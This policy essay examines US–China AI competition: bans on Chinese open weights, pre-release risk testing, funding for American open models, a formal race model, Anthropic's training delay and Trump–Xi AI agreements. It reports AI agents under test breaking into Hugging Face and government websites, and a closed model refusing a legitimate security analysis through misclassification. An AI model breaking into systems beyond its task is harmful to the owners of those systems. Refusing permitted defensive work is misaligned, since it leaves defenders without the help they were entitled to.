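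Proving who copied what is difficult. After Kimi K3 came out, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably appeared too late to matter. Just Security proposes that companies take such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. But in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent electronically, so companies would probably need a new law or have to sue elsewhere.

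Even a successful case would not recover weights people had already downloaded. Penalties might deter the next campaign if the developer wants American customers, investors or chips, but they would matter less to a company that already expects to have none of these.

### Why a general ban would be difficult

A general ban on Chinese weights would raise a free-speech problem. Outlook India quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who warns that a ban on freely available models could conflict with the First Amendment. American appeals courts have treated source code as protected speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court also struck down a law that required people to ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it.

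Whether model weights count as speech is unsettled. The government could argue that weights are more like a machine, because they are trillions of numbers that people don't read to learn an opinion. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a model's main output is text.

The government would cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court relied heavily on TikTok's collection of data from about 170 million Americans. That reasoning applies well to a ban on DeepSeek's app but poorly to a ban on downloaded copies of its model, which send no data to DeepSeek.

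Officials have also discussed using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions. Congress exempted "information or informational materials" from that power, and in 2020 judges relied partly on the exemption to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A ban on model weights would have to overcome the same objection.

A ban on Chinese models would stop law-abiding companies from using them, but not criminals or foreign attackers. The government could order Hugging Face and the cloud companies to remove Qwen, but copies would remain on private machines and foreign websites. It couldn't find them all by comparing file hashes, because changing a single weight produces a different hash.

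A ban could also harm cybersecurity defenders. When an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. An American open-weight model of similar quality could also have done the job, so the episode supports access to open-weight models more than access to Chinese models in particular.

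The industry has strongly opposed restrictions. Just Security reports that 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the administration to keep open models available, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures against Chinese companies that distil American models. Both sides have a financial stake, since many of the signatories save money by using Chinese models and Anthropic loses customers to them.

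The committees' chairmen have not proposed a general ban. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they accept that companies have practical reasons to use Chinese models and call for tailored safeguards in high-risk applications.

### Testing every model

Just Security proposes instead that models, whoever built them, pass tests for serious risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before they can be sold in the United States. Regulators could withdraw a model that failed later. One bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI oversee a network of auditors. China would have little basis for calling the principle unfair, since it already screens public AI services, including foreign ones, for political content.

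Current American policy does none of this for open models. Axios reports that under the White House framework, companies may voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models once they are public.

Testing a closed model is simpler because the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model if testers find a problem, as Anthropic can with Claude. An open model needs a harsher test, since its users can retrain it. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with its own closed o3 model and with other open models. It released gpt-oss after concluding that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk.

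If new open models are judged against existing ones, a developer can defend each release by showing that it is only slightly more dangerous than what is already public. A long series of such releases could raise the danger considerably without any one developer being responsible for much of it. An absolute limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this, but if it bound only American companies, attackers could still use Chinese models.

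Timing is another difficulty. The British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, so testers can work quickly when a developer sells access first. But neither government could have stopped the release, and afterwards they could only have responded to a bad result by warning users and telling American hosts to remove the model. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers open a model only as far as its demonstrated safety allows. The system would have to apply before a model's weights are published, and in China it would need Beijing's cooperation.

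A test that ignores a model's origin would be good at finding dangerous abilities but bad at finding a fault that a hostile government had hidden. Such tests therefore suit abilities that anyone could misuse, such as writing code that attacks software. Restrictions based on origin suit government systems and power grids, where one hidden fault could be serious and the operator can afford to use another supplier.

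### How good are American open models?

Users would lose much less from restrictions if American open models were as good as Chinese ones. The committees and Uren both say they are not, but on Raschka's measure the best American open model is less than three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, a smaller gap than their descriptions might suggest.

| American models | Evidence of capability | Evidence of adoption | Developer's main business |
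|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Dates from August 2025, so well behind today's leaders | The larger model had 20 times the downloads of the tenth-placed model in its size class after 180 days | Closed models |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | AI Singapore chose it for reasoning and coding | Its Super version had 11 times the tenth-placed model's downloads after 60 days | Chips |
| Google's Gemma | Small models that suit phones and speech | Google's models had 418 million downloads in the first seven months of 2026 | Advertising and cloud computing |
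| Amazon's Ergo | 84 days behind the best Chinese open model | – | Retail and cloud computing |

The Google figure covers all its models on Hugging Face. Qwen's figure over the same period was almost five times as large. American developers have competitive open models at several sizes, but none of them matches Qwen's range or its many derivatives. In early 2026 Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* judged Gemma and other small American models clearly worse than Qwen. Sunbird AI's later move to Gemma shows that this is not true for every use.

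In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, or it will cede open models to China. An American model could help companies that worry about Beijing's influence, but users could still remove its safeguards, and criminals and China's military could download it too. They already have Kimi, so a model that merely matched it would add little. A much better one would give them new abilities, so the government would have to decide how far ahead of Chinese models it wants an open American model to be.

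### Who would pay?

The earlier estimate for a final run of $10^{26}$ operations was $140 million. Research, failed experiments and salaries might bring the cost of the whole project to ten times that, though the multiple is only a guess. Each new generation would then cost $1.4 billion, and the developer would have to give the result away and start on the next one.

OpenAI and Google can afford to build open models, but a free model near the frontier would compete with the closed ones they sell, so they have good reason to publish smaller or older models instead. According to Interconnects, few companies have a strong financial reason to build open models. Nvidia is the exception because it sells the chips people need to run them.

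If Nvidia keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, a $1.4 billion model pays for itself once it brings in $2.8 billion of extra sales. That is about a twentieth of what Jefferies expected the November chip rules to cost Nvidia in a year. But Americans who run Kimi also buy Nvidia's chips, so only sales that a Chinese model would not have produced should count. Nvidia's incentive would grow if Chinese developers designed their models mainly for Huawei's hardware. Amazon can likewise earn money from Chinese models by hosting them, but with Ergo it avoids Moonshot's licence terms and the risk of a sudden ban.

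Public funding has been small by comparison. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million over five years for fully open models. The whole sum would pay for roughly one final training run of $10^{26}$ operations. In October 2025 private investors put $2 billion into Reflection AI, an American start-up that promised open frontier models, but the investors will expect a return.

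The House committees propose a national open-weight initiative that would give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to closed American models for training. Federal agencies would be the first large group of customers. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fight the access proposal, since it would let competitors distil their models legally. The fee for generating the training examples might be only a few million dollars, but the two companies would want far more than that to help create a free substitute for their own products.

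The Energy Department might supply the computing power. Its Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. The founding order calls for models for particular scientific fields but does not commit the department to publishing a general-purpose one. In October 2025, the department announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Its chips would finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days even at the speed assumed earlier for the older H100. Scientists would have to give up the machine for that time, and the developer would still need money and chips for the experiments that come before the run.

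Federal purchasing may not solve the funding problem, because if the weights are free, an agency can buy access from the cheapest host, which may pay the developer nothing. The government would have to pay the developer directly, perhaps through a contract for regular releases or a prize, like the research competition that the committees suggest. With a prize, taxpayers would pay only for a model that reaches the required standard and is open to everyone, but entrants would need enough money to train it first, which favours companies like Nvidia and Amazon.

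Other proposals are cheaper but would achieve less. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. Legal protection could persuade a cautious company to publish a model it has already trained, but it would not pay for the training.

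Congress provided $5 billion to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. If the guess above is right, the same amount would pay for between three and four generations of an American open model. At the current pace of releases, that might last two or three years, after which more funding would be needed.

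## Does the rivalry leave room for agreement on dangerous AI?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to alert each other to serious incidents, but neither has agreed to slow down or to limit what its companies build. People who want stronger commitments argue that competition makes every developer less careful. Their opponents reply that a country with a comfortable lead can be more cautious than one in a close race. Both arguments fit the same simple model.

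### Why a race makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

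A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between them. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with the same safety level, neither of which knows how capable either of them is. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. It also loses $\varepsilon/2$, because it would have won half the time anyway and its AI is now more dangerous. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

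$$s = \frac{\mu}{2e}, \qquad \text{chance of disaster} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{2e}$$

This holds when $\mu$ is less than $2e$. Above that, skill matters so much more than risk-taking that both teams take full precautions.

With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both teams would do twice as well if both took full precautions, since each would still win half the time and there would be no disaster. But if one team takes full precautions, the other gains by cutting corners. An agreement that both could trust would solve this problem.

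More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The model gives these chances of disaster for two teams when $\mu = 1$:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and so does one that knows its rival is close behind.

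American officials talk as if the two countries were almost as hostile as they could be. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

### Where the model fits badly

The percentages are not forecasts, and several of the assumptions are wrong for the present rivalry. In the model, the race has one finish line, and only the winner's precautions matter. But Claude, GPT and Kimi are all in use at once, and the attacker who breached South Korean banks in 2026 used a DeepSeek model, not the world's best one, so a follower's carelessness can do harm too.

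In the model, the teams' capabilities are also independent, and precautions only slow a team down. Chinese developers, however, learn from American research and sometimes from the answers of American AI models. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

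The model's biggest mismatch with a two-country rivalry is that its teams are developers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other at least as closely as either does with Moonshot. If China dropped out, the race would continue with fewer teams. That would reduce the risk somewhat, because in the version without information, five teams with $\mu = e = 1$ face an 80 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 50 per cent for two.

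### What a lead can buy

The case for keeping an American lead follows from the version in which everyone knows everyone else's capability. This version is probably closest to today's situation, since public tests rank every released model.

Suppose the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets $s(1 - e)$. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as $s - \Delta$ is no greater than $s(1 - e)$, so the leader can afford

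$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity the leader can spend exactly its lead on precautions. If dropping all precautions would save a developer six months (an invented figure), a three-month lead pays for half of them and leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. An eight-month lead pays for all of them.

In this model, chip controls that lengthen the lead therefore reduce the danger, unless they also increase enmity between the two sides. If the lead grew from three months to four while enmity rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.83 to 0.74.

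Bessent makes a different argument for an American lead. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called such a lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. That is a reason to give American defenders better tools, but it doesn't require anyone to use the lead to proceed more cautiously.

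How much a pause sets the leader back depends on how the rival makes progress. Suppose the leader stops for six weeks (1.4 months) and both developers otherwise advance at the same speed. The table counts months from the start of the pause.

| Lead before the pause | Rival advances independently | Rival only learns from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Falls to 1.6 months and stays there | Falls to 1.6 months, then returns to 3 by month 4.4 |
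| 8 months | Falls to 6.6 months and stays there | Falls to 6.6 months, then returns to 8 by month 9.4 |

The imitator keeps moving at first because it is still working through the leader's earlier advances. Once it reaches the point where the leader stopped, it also has to wait six weeks. Chinese developers are somewhere between pure imitators and fully independent developers. If half their progress depends on American advances, about three weeks of the loss would be permanent.

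A developer can delay a model's release without delaying its training. If it uses a new model internally but withholds it from customers, it slows imitators, who cannot distil a model they cannot query, while its own research continues. This kind of delay gives the public little protection if the developer is careless with the model internally.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give the company time to protect model weights better and improve alignment (making a model behave as people intend). No incident had prompted it. A passage in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) calls six weeks "very substantial" because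 the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months.

Six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead over China by Amodei's estimate, and 45 per cent by Raschka's 93-day figure. The actual loss could be smaller, because Anthropic delayed one training run and not all its research, or larger, because it is also moving staff to other work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have switched to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will join them.

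The United States probably loses very little. If Anthropic falls back, OpenAI or Google can take first place, and China is no closer to the best American model than before. But the pause also does little to slow the frontier, so it doesn't test whether a national lead improves safety. That test would require all the leading American companies to wait.

In September, Amodei called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) so that work on the risks could keep up. He now wants a law that would let regulators block training or deployment when a model's abilities outrun its safeguards. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A complete 90-day halt would use up almost all of a 93-day lead, but this rule would shorten the lead by less because researchers could keep working with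 older models.

He opposes a complete halt, partly because, as he says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He would coordinate with China on safety but keep the export controls. In the model's terms, he wants to protect $\Delta$ but use up some of it.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic undermines its own aim by competing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because this draws others into the same competition. thezvi also thinks Anthropic could set an example on safety from second place. This is a serious objection, but a company well behind the leaders would learn less about the most dangerous models and have less influence over other companies.

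Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the more practical problem that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the schedule probably did change, but the company is still the only source for the dates.

### Is China running the same race?

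Some critics dispute that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence the Chinese government is in such a race, and that American talk of one could help to start it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the analyst Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on human-level AI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use.

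Beijing's plans fit this description. Its 2025 AI Plus policy sets targets for use, including getting AI agents and smart devices to more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027. Its behaviour over chips fits even better, because it has left 600,000 Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong. It would be unlikely to do that if it expected the next year of computing power to decide the rivalry for the rest of the century.

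Chinese companies fit the critics' account less well. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said since the company's early days that its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025, and the company has since planned models two to four times the size of Qwen4-Max. The Politburo also called for attention to AGI in April 2023, though the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI.

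The critics are therefore probably right about the government's priorities today, but wrong if they extend the claim to the leading laboratories. The laboratories decide how carefully to train a model, but the government controls their chips, licences and some of their funding. American developers would race each other even if no one in Beijing cared about superintelligence.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

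Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May meeting set up boards for trade and investment. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* credits the May and September meetings together with improving communication on AI risks, but the named AI mechanisms appear in the September statements.

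In a fact sheet on that summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The dialogue's name reflects Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", so it is not evidence that China has adopted superintelligence as a goal. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the talks and the channel, and said that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. The Greek site InfoCom pointed out that nobody specified which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

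Trump ruled out anything stronger. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, more than the two to eight months testers have measured. He said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. This suspicion has some basis. If both countries agreed never to exceed some level of ability, China would reach that level a few months after the United States, and the American lead would be gone. A pause of equal length would preserve the lead if both countries kept to it.

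The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but it mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. The White House had not published its own account shortly after the meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, so the military pledge rests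 on Bessent's word alone. The pledge would extend a November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist" regulation of AI, though Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* also quotes him as saying that the technology has some negative aspects and needs care.

### What each side could check

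| Commitment | Who has announced it | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on risks | Both | Yes |
| Incident channel | Both | Only that someone answers |
| Exchange of testing methods | United States | Partly, by trying the methods |
| Humans involved in major military action | United States | Hardly at all |

An incident channel between the two governments can be useful without much verification. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government websites. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American state, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But a real attacker would also say it was an accident, so the explanation would need technical records to support it.

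The military pledge is nearly impossible to verify because the same software can either recommend a target to an officer or fire without an officer's approval, and an operator can secretly switch between the two.

Neither country has promised to limit training, and such a promise would be difficult partly because training is easy to hide. At the chip speed assumed earlier, $10^{26}$ operations take four weeks on about 100,000 H100s, or about 5 per cent of the compute in China. Satellites can show a data centre's size and cooling, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Better algorithms make training easier to hide each year. If they keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model a year later, in the same four weeks, with about 17,000 chips.

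Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way round this. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights held in their memory, and developers would keep enough records for inspectors to confirm which training run had produced those weights. Inspectors would also have to know where the chips are. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China is more than six times what the hidden run above would need, and Huawei's chips would require the same system. Both countries would have to let a rival's inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

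### Weights that nobody can recall

Open weights make it easier to test released models, which is one part of verification. American and British testers examined Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, and anyone can now test it on their own machines. Chinese officials cannot do the same with Claude because they don't have its weights, so Washington can examine China's released models more closely than Beijing can examine America's. Open weights don't help verify models that either side keeps private.

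A promise not to publish the weights of models with certain dangerous abilities would also be easy to monitor, since a release only works if people can find it. A government could still pass off a deliberate release as a leak. Both governments would have to change policy, because the White House does not restrict open models once they are public and Beijing's draft rule would license their publication automatically. China would give up more, because its developers depend on open releases to win users abroad. Washington would probably have to offer something in return, and Chinese companies most want access to rented chips, which Washington has just restricted.

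A US–China agreement on dangerous AI would bind nearly all the companies that can now train a frontier model, but not the people who already have the weights of a powerful one. A criminal group in a third country could still strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and train it further. A French or Gulf developer could also publish a model that neither the US nor China would allow.

The restriction would also weaken with time. If a dangerous ability takes a $140 million training run today, the same sixfold yearly improvement would cut the cost to about $4 million in two years, which many more developers could afford. The two governments would have those two years to repair software and prepare defences. It is already too late to hold back hacking abilities at the level of GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. The governments could still hold back stronger attack tools, or serious help with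 biological weapons, if testers found these abilities before a developer published the weights.
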